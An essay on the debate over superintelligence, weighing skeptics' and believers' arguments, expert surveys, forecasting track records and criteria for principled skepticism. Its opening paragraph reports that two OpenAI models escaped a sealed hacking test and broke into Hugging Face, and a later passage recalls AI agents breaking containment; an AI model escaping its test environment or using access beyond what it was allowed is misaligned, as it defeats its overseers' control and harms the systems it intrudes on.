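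Newport also argues that pursuing superintelligence does harm whether or not anyone achieves it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test of their hacking ability and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Newport compares the test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a highway, hoping that one will win a navigation contest. This would be a good argument for stricter safety rules even if superintelligence were impossible.

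O'Sullivan's best argument is about who decides how AI is used. He says executives present superintelligence as inevitable, which makes their own choices look unavoidable. Citizens can decide whether the police should use an algorithm to predict crime without understanding how it works, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. He says none of his proposals depends on whether superintelligence arrives, so a reader could accept them all and still expect it within ten years.

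Sacks has also given reasons. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his observation that the leading companies' models perform about equally well and keep overtaking one another. This is evidence against the fear that one company's AI will suddenly leave the others behind, but much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because several companies could accelerate together.

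### Dismissing the skeptics

Skeptics get similar treatment, although much of it comes from people defending the importance of today's AI rather than the prospect of superintelligence. Skeptics are most often accused of denial. In late 2025 the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg wrote in VentureBeat that "the overblown AI bubble narrative is a societal defense mechanism." He argued that people fear losing their place as the most intelligent beings on Earth, so they have entered denial, the first stage of grief. Mounk's *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* calls attempts to play down the coming upheaval "little more than cope," slang for a story people tell themselves for comfort.

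Mind Matters (2026) objected that Rosenberg named none of the people he was diagnosing. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) wrote that the word "denialism" is a way to dismiss critics "out of hand." Bender and Alex Hanna wrote a book about the harms they attribute to the AI industry, so it is hard to describe them as avoiding the subject.

A second charge is that skeptics are protecting their status. Ynetnews' *Why even the smartest minds are in denial about AI* says, "They are using their high IQ to protect their ego," and adds that more intelligent people are better at inventing brilliant arguments against facts they dislike. On this theory, a skeptic's brilliant argument is just more evidence of ego protection. In his talk, Cegłowski wonders whether, conversely, very intelligent people are especially vulnerable to conversion by arguments for superintelligence.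 Together, the two theories would let someone ignore every clever argument on either side.

The charge that skeptics don't use the tools is sometimes fair. Mounk criticizes a *New Yorker* essay in which Jia Tolentino called AI "frankly gross" and admitted, "I have never used ChatGPT." A person who has never used a chatbot is poorly placed to judge what it can do. But Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns to research would be just as strong if he had never used one.

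Rosenberg comes close to accusing skeptics of seeking attention when he writes that journalists and influencers "can't write the word 'slop' enough times." He also says that AI is far more capable than most computer scientists predicted five years earlier. That earlier skeptics were wrong is relevant to how much we should trust skeptical forecasts, but it can't show that a particular new argument is wrong.

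Mounk also makes arguments about the technology itself. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots," meaning that they only repeat statistical patterns in text. Mounk replies that a machine that does in seconds what used to take skilled people weeks will change the world, however it works inside. He attributes slow productivity growth to the time hospitals and companies need to reorganize. A skeptic can answer these points with evidence, but can't answer the charge of denial that way, because any answer counts as another symptom of denial.

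### When motives matter

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where the belief came from. If an umbrella seller tells you that it is raining, his wish to sell you an umbrella doesn't make the claim false. You can ignore his motive if you can look out a window, but if you are in a basement and have only his word, it is sensible to take his motive into account.

MIRI makes the same point with two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. "You're a clown" is an equally good reply to both, so it can't help anyone decide which is right. Subtracting 2 twice from each side of the second equation gives 0 = 1, an objection that works only against the clown who is wrong.

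Motives can also matter when an argument seems easy to check. An estate agent may tell you about a house's sunny garden and new roof without mentioning the damp. You can verify everything she said and still be misled. The same can happen when a company publishes only the tests its model did well on, or a skeptic lists only those it failed.

Suppose the head of an AI company predicts, while raising money, that superintelligence will arrive within ten years. Omar had thought the chance of that was 10 percent. If superintelligence is coming, there is a 95 percent chance that she would predict it. If it isn't, there is still an 80 percent chance, because investors like to hear it. Her prediction should therefore raise Omar's estimate only to about 12 percent. If she had said that superintelligence wasn't coming, he should have lowered his estimate to less than 3 percent, because the chance of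 her saying so is 5 percent if it is coming and 20 percent if it isn't. With these invented numbers, her statement is much stronger evidence when it goes against her interests.

On July 25, 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Newport mentions that OpenAI is interested in selling shares to the public, so Altman had a reason to sound excited. But Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, addressed the claim without guessing at his motives. They used the 1993 definition by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. They replied that today's models can't change themselves while running, and that people start every new round of training.

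The first reply is weaker than it looks, because an AI can contribute to recursive self-improvement by helping to build its successor. The second is stronger. People still direct AI research, so Altman's claim was premature by Vinge's definition, and anyone can check this without knowing how much money he hopes to raise.

A company's interests do matter when it reports results that nobody outside can check. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic deserves more trust than Anthropic's own would, because METR doesn't sell Anthropic's models. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers still have to rely partly on the company's word.

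Some facts suggest that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. Its cofounders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2026 the company called for the world to have the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A cynic could call this marketing too. Newport once suggested that Anthropic deserved a Nobel Prize in marketing, according to Observational Epidemiology's *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026). But by September, conversations with people connected to Anthropic and OpenAI had led him to think that sincere belief drove much of what he considered their irresponsible behavior. If he is right, the marketing charge is largely mistaken, but sincere people can still be wrong about superintelligence.

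That also applies to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). Giving up a good job is a sign of sincerity. But suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of resigning with such a warning even if there is nothing to warn about. There is then an 86 percent chance that at least one will. A single resignation is therefore weak evidence, and Coxon's reasons matter more than his leaving.

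### Refusing to engage

Cegłowski has a more thoughtful defense of not arguing at all. He imagines visitors in robes who say a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take what he calls the inside view, you consider their arguments and find after an hour that you can't answer them. If you take the outside view, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison. He thinks you should trust the outside view and close the door, and treat believers in superintelligence in much the same way.

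The psychiatrist Scott Alexander explains why this can be rational in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on the blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and found it completely convincing. Then he read the rebuttals, which were just as convincing, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He found other cranks' theories almost as persuasive, though they contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, and decided to believe the professors.

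The reasoning is sound. Suppose Dan finds 90 percent of true theories about ancient history convincing, but also 90 percent of false ones. Finding a theory convincing then gives him no evidence that it is true, so he should ignore the feeling. Now suppose a historian is convinced by 90 percent of true theories but only 10 percent of false ones. If she gave a theory a 1 percent chance before hearing the argument for it, being convinced should raise that to about 8 percent.

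So someone can reasonably refuse to engage if they know little about AI, have often fallen for clever arguments and don't have to make any decision that depends on the answer. Refusing is less reasonable for a legislator who has to vote on AI rules, and unreasonable for anyone who publishes confident opinions on the subject, though Cegłowski himself did engage.

Refusing also justifies less than people often think. Dan's method leaves him with either his earlier beliefs or those of the experts. Historians agree that Velikovsky was wrong, but AI researchers don't agree about superintelligence, so deferring to them would leave Dan uncertain. He can say he isn't persuaded, but if he calls superintelligence a fairy tale, he takes on a burden of proof.

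Bender's refusal is different. The business professor Ethan Mollick had asked critics to test AI on the hardest tasks they could before giving up on it. Bender replied that testing the companies' products wasn't her job, and that she cared more about labor, data and the industry's power. It's fair to focus on those subjects, and nobody has to test a chatbot before opposing a data center, but critics who won't test the tools need someone else's evidence for claims about what the tools can't do.

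MIRI objects that using the outside view means rejecting true but unusual claims along with false ones. Suppose the agronomist Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding wheat, had predicted that he would save a billion lives. Nearly everyone who predicts this is wrong, so anyone using the outside view would have rejected his prediction too. MIRI accepts that such errors are tolerable when we can easily test the claim later, but not when waiting for the test could be disastrous.

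The outside view can also change as the group of believers changes. In 2017, MIRI could already name Geoffrey Hinton and several other prominent researchers who took the subject seriously. Someone who judges ideas by who takes them seriously should find superintelligence more respectable now than in 2016, whatever they think of the arguments.

### Doubt and hype as political tools

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research rather than attack the findings directly, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Fossil fuel companies later encouraged doubt about climate science in a similar way.

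In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked whether people might use doubt about superintelligence for the same purpose. He called skepticism politicized when people express it for reasons other than understanding the subject better. He found hints of this among academics protecting their field's reputation and executives who might fear regulation, but he found no advertising campaigns or other expensive operations. He took no position on whether the skeptics were right.

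Baum thought such a campaign could work even better than the tobacco companies' had. Many of the leading experts on AI also build it, whereas the experts on cancer didn't grow tobacco. Many computer scientists already doubted superintelligence because earlier promises about AI had failed, so companies wouldn't have to pay anyone to be skeptical. The question would also be hard to settle by experiment, since the experiment might cause the disaster. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks where people get their information.

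The kind of funding Baum looked for has since appeared. In 2025 technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of political groups that opposes many AI regulations. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* put the funding at more than $100 million. One aim was "to quash a philosophical debate" about AI overpowering humanity, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*.

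But the campaign's message has differed from the one Baum expected. Marketing agencies working for a sister organization offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat, according to the newsletter Obsolete. That is an argument for building AI quickly, and people can accept it without doubting superintelligence. Sacks came closer to Baum's prediction in August 2025 when he said, while serving in government, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." But he gave reasons, and his statement alone doesn't show that he was insincere.

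AI companies have a reason not to copy the tobacco strategy exactly. Doubt that smoking caused cancer only helped cigarette makers, but a company that attracts investors by promising superintelligence can't easily tell legislators that it's impossible.

Baum recognized that companies might do the reverse and express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for the environment. O'Sullivan believes this is happening and calls Anthropic's emphasis on safety "elaborate safety theatre." His theory doesn't fit the company's spending well. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group set up to oppose Leading the Future, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to fund Public First, although Anthropic might hope for rules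 that suit it better than its rivals.

People who warn about AI also pay for publicity. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an eight-week fellowship for online creators who had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, such as automation or the risk of catastrophe. Whichever side a video takes, viewers have good reason to ask who paid for it, especially if it relies on claims they can't check.

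## Whether skepticism is the contrarian view, and whose forecasts held up

Whether it is contrarian to doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen depends on where one is. At The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI met many people who expected human-level AI soon, but had a harder time finding skeptics who think AI is practically useless. In universities, believers often feel outnumbered. One doctoral student told interviewers that anyone who raises the subject there risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy often treat human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies pursue it in earnest.

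So the word "contrarian" tells us very little until somebody names the group.

### What each group believes

The doctoral student's remark comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities and five worked elsewhere. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, "faster and better than the last time," until the process no longer needs people.

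Only one or two of the 25 researchers rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, depending on which of the paper's two counts you use. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, and 11 mentioned computing power as a possible limit.

The sample is small, and the researchers didn't choose it at random. They found some participants by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement," and others through recommendations. They invited 182 people, and 157 did not take part. The share of those invited who accept recursive self-improvement could therefore be anywhere from about 13 percent, if all 157 reject it, to about 99 percent, if none do.

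Larger surveys are mostly about dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Grace and colleagues also asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation. From 774 answers, AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, calculated a 50 percent chance by 2116. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the second date should not be later than the first, but it was 69 years later. Either date, quoted alone as what AI researchers think, partly reflects how the question was worded.

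The same survey asked some participants about an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could change the pace of technological progress in less than five years. A researcher could accept this argument without predicting an explosion, because they might doubt that AI will ever do nearly all research and development.

Estimates in older surveys did not move steadily toward earlier dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040–2050. The 2022 survey gave 2060, but the dates are hard to compare because the groups and questions differed. The subject has become more respectable, however. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote that the vast majority of his colleagues were deeply skeptical of the inventor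 Ray Kurzweil's predictions of a singularity.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert expects AI to be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the century." That is a very big change, but much slower than the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in early 2025. He forecast systems "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

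The average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that events had come closest to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. This figure is a forecast of the panel's judgments, not the probability of rapid progress. An expert would give the same answer if they were certain that the panel would split 23 to 77, or if they saw a 23 percent chance of progress so obvious that everybody agreed about it. The institute originally reported the figure as a plain probability, and corrected it after critics complained.

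The public seems to expect slower progress than experts do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports forecasts of when AI would beat top human forecasters on a test called ForecastBench. The public's median forecast was 2033 and the experts' was 2030. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, gave the earliest date, 2028. All three dates may be too late. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute said AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test.

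### How much a majority proves

A majority is good evidence when its members know something about the question and reach their opinions separately. Suppose 25 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they answer independently, the majority will be right about 85 percent of the time. If 24 of them copy the 25th, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time, although the unanimous vote will look more impressive.

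AI researchers are somewhere between these cases. Interview participants generally said their colleagues thought much as they did. Hearing the same opinion from ten people at Anthropic, or from ten professors in one department, is weaker evidence than hearing it from ten people who formed it independently.

Disagreeing with a majority is weak evidence against a view. It isn't evidence for the view either, although people sometimes treat it that way. Szilard and the designers of perpetual motion machines all disagreed with leading physicists, but only Szilard was right. A skeptic about superintelligence may be in the minority at a Berkeley conference and in the majority at a university seminar, but her arguments are equally good in both places.

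### Whether to defer to the experts

Most of us can't check an argument about training runs or the productivity of research, so it usually makes sense to defer to people who can. A patient who disagrees with 90 out of 100 oncologists about her tumor should suspect that she is wrong.

But oncologists have seen thousands of tumors, and nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. The relevant knowledge is also spread across several fields. An engineer at an AI company may know best whether AI can write the code for a training run. Economists can help judge whether new ideas get harder to find faster than AI can add researchers. Hinton and Bengio, who helped write the GovAI paper that takes an explosion seriously, are experts on neural networks, but that doesn't make them experts on every part of the question.

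The second difficulty is that people choose where to work. Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 200 expect an explosion and 800 don't. Half of the believers and 5 percent of the skeptics take jobs at AI companies. The companies then employ 100 believers and 40 skeptics, so 71 percent of their researchers expect an explosion, compared with 12 percent of researchers elsewhere. The two groups disagree sharply even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

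Another possible explanation is that people inside the leading companies expect rapid progress partly because they have seen more of it. A researcher who used to work at one of these companies told Field and colleagues that insiders had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Both explanations could be true, and interviewing each person once can't separate them. It would help to ask researchers what they expect before they join a company, and again a year later.

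The four participants who had left leading companies had seen the work from inside but no longer depended on it for their salaries. They were divided on whether the path to automated AI research was clear, while most current employees said it was. Four people are too few to settle the matter, and those who leave a company may have been more skeptical to begin with.

Academics have incentives too. Skeptical participants said that AI companies had reason to exaggerate because they needed investors. But one company researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding, and a professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." A reader who discounts what company employees say because of their incentives should also discount what professors say, though perhaps by less.

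Surveys add another kind of selection bias, because people interested in a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. *Making AI Inevitable* reports that only 31 percent of the people Müller and Bostrom approached replied, and that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run themselves. The survey of 2,778 researchers drew on a much wider group, and most kinds of researcher responded at similar rates. This makes the bias less of a worry, although enthusiasts of each kind may still have been more likely to reply.

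A layperson who defers to experts can reasonably conclude that recursive self-improvement is a serious possibility, since even most of the academics interviewed accepted it. But deferring won't produce a reliable probability of an intelligence explosion, because nobody knows which experts to weight most heavily.

### Whose forecasts held up

Another way to choose whom to trust is to look at track records. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts on various subjects predicted threats to humanity. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, one aim was to learn whether people's accuracy over a few years is linked to what they predict over much longer periods.

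The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. As Williams notes, it happened in July 2025. One miss proves little, since about one in 43 of the events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3 percent chance will happen. But the mistake was part of a pattern. *Assessing near-term accuracy*, which covers 38 of the tournament's questions, found that both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI. They overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't cautious about all technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

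In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18 months.

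The table includes some of the forecasts Todd scored and some that believers got wrong.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI won't solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054 | AI produced a computer-checked proof for one in September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: AI will score 32 percent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | It scored 94 percent by September 2026 |
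| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic will have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | They reached $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: AI will score 85 percent on a leading coding test by mid-2025 | It scored 74.5 percent |
| Elon Musk, late 2024: AI will be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | It wasn't |
| Geoffrey Hinton: AI will make radiologists obsolete by 2021 | It didn't |

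More than 1,000 researchers took part in the survey in the first row, and their median estimate was wrong by 28 years. Todd did badly on mathematics too, giving a comparable result only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy."

Todd argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so his conclusion suits his position. But he reports his errors in detail and thinks he understands them. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he had assumed that it would partly return to its old pace. He had also misread benchmark scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent looks small, but it is a doubling, and three more doublings would bring the score to 32 percent.

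Skeptics did better on the economy. Todd and most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, gives believers a much worse record. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and judged four of them wrong. Besides Musk's and Hinton's, the failures were Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. This contradicts Todd's finding less than it seems to, because the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are usually the extreme ones. Five predictions are also too few for a reliable score.

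*AI 2027* offers a better test because it made many precise predictions. In the 2025 scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. They raised this to about 75 percent in July 2026, when they had more data. That is a good result for a scenario many readers considered wild, but both now forecast later dates. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

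Members of their organization also did well in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that three of them came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, though it names only staff who agreed to share their results. The last two, Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo, made their worst mistakes by expecting too much progress on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI does AI research.

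### What the record supports

Someone who has repeatedly underestimated AI deserves less trust the next time they predict what it won't be able to do. Suppose Nina gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning the Olympiad medal and Paul gave it 25 percent, about eleven times as high. A reader who trusted them equally before AI won the medal should now give considerably more weight to Paul's opinion about AI and mathematics.

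Readers can also correct a forecast for known errors instead of ignoring it. On Todd's figures, they may need to multiply the wait a company leader predicts by up to three. They should probably raise a superforecaster's estimate of next year's benchmark scores. Such corrections can go out of date, because forecasters learn. Todd says his own forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his mistakes at the end of 2025, and Chollet now expects human-level AI sooner than he used to.

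None of this settles whether an intelligence explosion will occur. Most of the forecasts were about AI's test scores or revenue. AI could exceed all of them because companies bought more chips and hired more people, without any self-sustaining feedback. The medal is therefore consistent with the view of Naam, who expects rapid progress but no explosion.

The most relevant predictions concern how much AI speeds up AI research, and believers overestimated this for 2025. Besides the errors on RE-Bench, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the speed-up was behind their schedule, mainly because their starting estimate was too high. They published this finding nine months before METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so their forecast might do better if they checked it again now. But believers' success in predicting mathematics scores doesn't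 prove that they are right about the feedback loop.

### A disagreement about history

*Making AI Inevitable*, a January 2025 study by the Georgetown University political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini, suggests that forecasters disagree less about AI than about how technology develops over long periods. It calls people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists." Strong transformationalists think this change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make such forecasts.

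Fisher and Severini argue that everyone in the dispute has to answer three questions, at least implicitly. Can something that isn't alive be intelligent, and could we tell? How far ahead can we sensibly predict technology? And will innovation speed up, stay steady or stagnate? They think science can't prove an answer to any of these.

The long argument between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis is their best example. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but thinks a new one always takes over and grows even faster. Modis thinks that technological progress as a whole will level off. The two men can't resolve this by looking at the past, and much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book came from Modis.

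The same data can support both of them. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years. Another that also starts at 1 and grows almost as fast at first, but has a ceiling of 1,000, reaches 31, and nobody could tell the two apart with ordinary measurements. After 15 years, the first has passed 32,000 and the second is at 970.

Predictions based on both kinds of curve have failed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who believed that thought accelerated by a fixed law, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted a curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72 percent of the population, though he warned that this wasn't a strict scientific forecast. Use in the United States is now about 92 percent and still rising.

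Fisher and Severini conclude that governments should consult historians, philosophers and political theorists as well as engineers. This seems right for claims about the next century but less convincing for the next few years, because measurement can provide some of the answers. Their question about whether innovation will outrun its bottlenecks is close to the question of whether r is above or below 1. Researchers have started to estimate the quantities that determine r, though so far they have done it badly. A historian can say how often growth has slowed in the past, but not whether this feedback loop is getting stronger.

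According to the study, belief in transformative AI can help bring it about. Companies and governments that think somebody will inevitably build it have a strong reason to build it first. This is another reason not to count believers as independent witnesses. If investors put billions of dollars into AI because researchers expect a breakthrough, and researchers then become more confident because of the investment, their added confidence is little new evidence about whether the breakthrough is possible, though the money may make it more likely.

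## How to tell principled skepticism from dismissal

The sociologist Marcello Truzzi distinguished doubt from dismissal in debates about the paranormal. In 1976 he helped found an American committee that investigated paranormal claims, and he came to think that many critics who called themselves skeptics didn't deserve the name. In a 1987 article he reserved it for people who say only that a claim hasn't been proved. Anyone who says the claim is false is also making a claim, he argued, and has to supply evidence for it. He called critics who skip that step "pseudo-skeptics."

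In one of Truzzi's examples, a critic discovers that the subject of a telepathy experiment had a chance to cheat. This makes the experiment much weaker evidence for telepathy. But Truzzi complained that many critics then assume the subject must have cheated, even without any sign of it. Critics of superintelligence make the same mistake if they find a gap in Good's argument and conclude that no intelligence explosion will happen.

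Truzzi also wanted skeptics to stay neutral about whatever nobody has proved, which is too strict. In *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?*, Pigliucci, the philosopher who criticized Chalmers's argument, says neutrality is the only sensible answer to whether the number of stars visible from Rome on a clear summer night is even, but would be a foolish answer to whether quantum mechanics is reliable. Most questions fall somewhere between, so a skeptic can think a claim very unlikely without claiming to have disproved it. Pigliucci adds that he needn't investigate yet another UFO sighting to think it very likely bunk. That seems fair, because investigators have explained so many earlier sightings. Superintelligence has no such record of checked cases, so a skeptic needs other grounds for thinking it unlikely.

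### Why "denial" fits badly

People who accuse AI skeptics of denial borrow the word from disputes about established science, such as climate science. *Science and Illusions* (2016) mentions a common definition of denialism as rejecting the undisputed, well-supported parts of a scientific consensus. By that definition, nobody can be a denier about the intelligence explosion, because researchers disagree about it. Superintelligence is also still a forecast, unlike the warming that climate deniers dispute, which scientists have already measured.

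The word "denial" fits better when someone rejects facts about present AI that anyone can check. A person who insists today that no AI could produce a new proof of an important theorem is denying a fact in much the ordinary sense.

*Science and Illusions* also argues that counting how many scientists agree is inconclusive at best, and that we have to separate good reasons for dissent from bad ones, regardless of how popular those reasons are. *The Standard Model of Cosmology* (2018), a skeptic's guide to the model, similarly places scientific skepticism between accepting every new idea and denialism. Neither work is about AI, but when scientists have not reached a consensus, judging the reasons is the only method left.

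### Williams's responsible skeptic

In November 2026 Williams described what good skepticism about AI would look like. It concerns three forecasts: that AI will probably do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. A "responsible" skeptic doubts these forecasts but accepts that AI is improving rapidly. She doesn't call today's systems fancy autocomplete, deny abilities they plainly have, or confidently predict that deep learning is about to "hit a wall." Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the responsible skeptics.

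His most basic condition is that the skeptic doesn't assume that human abilities depend on mysterious mechanisms no machine could copy. This is a condition on what she believes, while most of the others concern how well she keeps up with the facts. Lucas believed that the mind is not a machine, but he argued for it from a theorem and answered Putnam's objection. He was probably wrong. But if we call him irresponsible because of his conclusion, we have settled the dispute by definition. It would be fairer to use tests that people could pass whatever they conclude, and that believers have to pass too. Here are six:

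1. They say exactly which claim they deny or defend.
2. They answer the strongest version of the opposing view.
3. Their conclusion is no stronger than their argument.
4. They describe present AI accurately.
5. They say what would change their mind.
6. They hold both sides to the same standard.

Someone who merely calls superintelligence nonsense hasn't said which of several separate claims they reject. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement*, a LessWrong post, gives critics specific claims to dispute, because it numbers four propositions and states a level of confidence in them. The author accepts that AI will be used to speed up AI research, but doubts only that each speed-up will lead to the next until there is an explosion.

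A principled skeptic also answers the believers' actual arguments, which may not be the version most people have heard. Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's reply to Chollet that popularity doesn't matter if we want to know the facts, just as it doesn't matter whether Deepak Chopra's books on quantum mechanics outsell those of any physicist. The blogger at Deep Dish, who used to fear superintelligence and now doubts it, admitted to being "pretty embarrassed" by other skeptics. The blogger said most of them either called the idea science fiction or committed the genetic fallacy by explaining why people believe it without showing that it is wrong. The blogger set out the believers' case in four steps before attacking it.

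The strength of a conclusion is easy to check, because writers tend to put the strongest version in the title. If a paper has "never" in its title but shows only that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, its argument doesn't support the title.

Believers can also be judged by how accurately they describe present AI. One reader asked Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, whether he had a real job in which he used AI all day. Patel conceded that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematics problem but can't work as his video editor.

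A skeptic who says "I'll believe it when I see a superintelligence" has named something that would change her mind, but it would come too late to be useful. She needs to name a sign that could appear earlier. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and other skeptics said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems.

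As for the last test, Truzzi criticized believers too. The criminologist Cesare Lombroso had defended a medium named Palladino by arguing that the existence of wigs doesn't disprove the existence of real hair. That is true, but the same argument would protect any medium, however often investigators caught her cheating. A simple check is whether you would accept the same argument from the other side. A skeptic fails this test by rejecting OpenAI's figures as marketing when AI does well but quoting them when it does badly.

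### The tests applied

The table grades five skeptics and one believer. The grades are rough, and a reader could reasonably move some of them by a step.

| | Names the claim | Answers the best case | Conclusion fits argument | Accurate about present AI | Says what would change their mind | Same standard for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | Yes | Partly | Yes | Little depends on it | Partly | Yes |
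| Naam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chollet in 2017 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, for 2017 | No | Partly |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Newport | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Patel | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Thorstad's great strength is that he defines his target before he criticizes it, and doesn't claim to have disproved it. He responds to Chalmers and Bostrom, who made the best-known philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion. But his definition is so strict that his criticism largely doesn't apply to milder forecasts, such as GovAI's. He also asks for much stronger evidence without saying how strong it would need to be.

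Naam starts by accepting that AI is already helping to improve itself and that narrow superintelligence exists, both of which other skeptics dispute. He then asks whether even a fully automated self-improvement loop would accelerate out of control. He gives a numerical estimate of the loop's strength that others can check, and he admits he could be wrong. The weak point in his argument is his claim that there was no sign of acceleration, because METR's later findings at Anthropic count against it.

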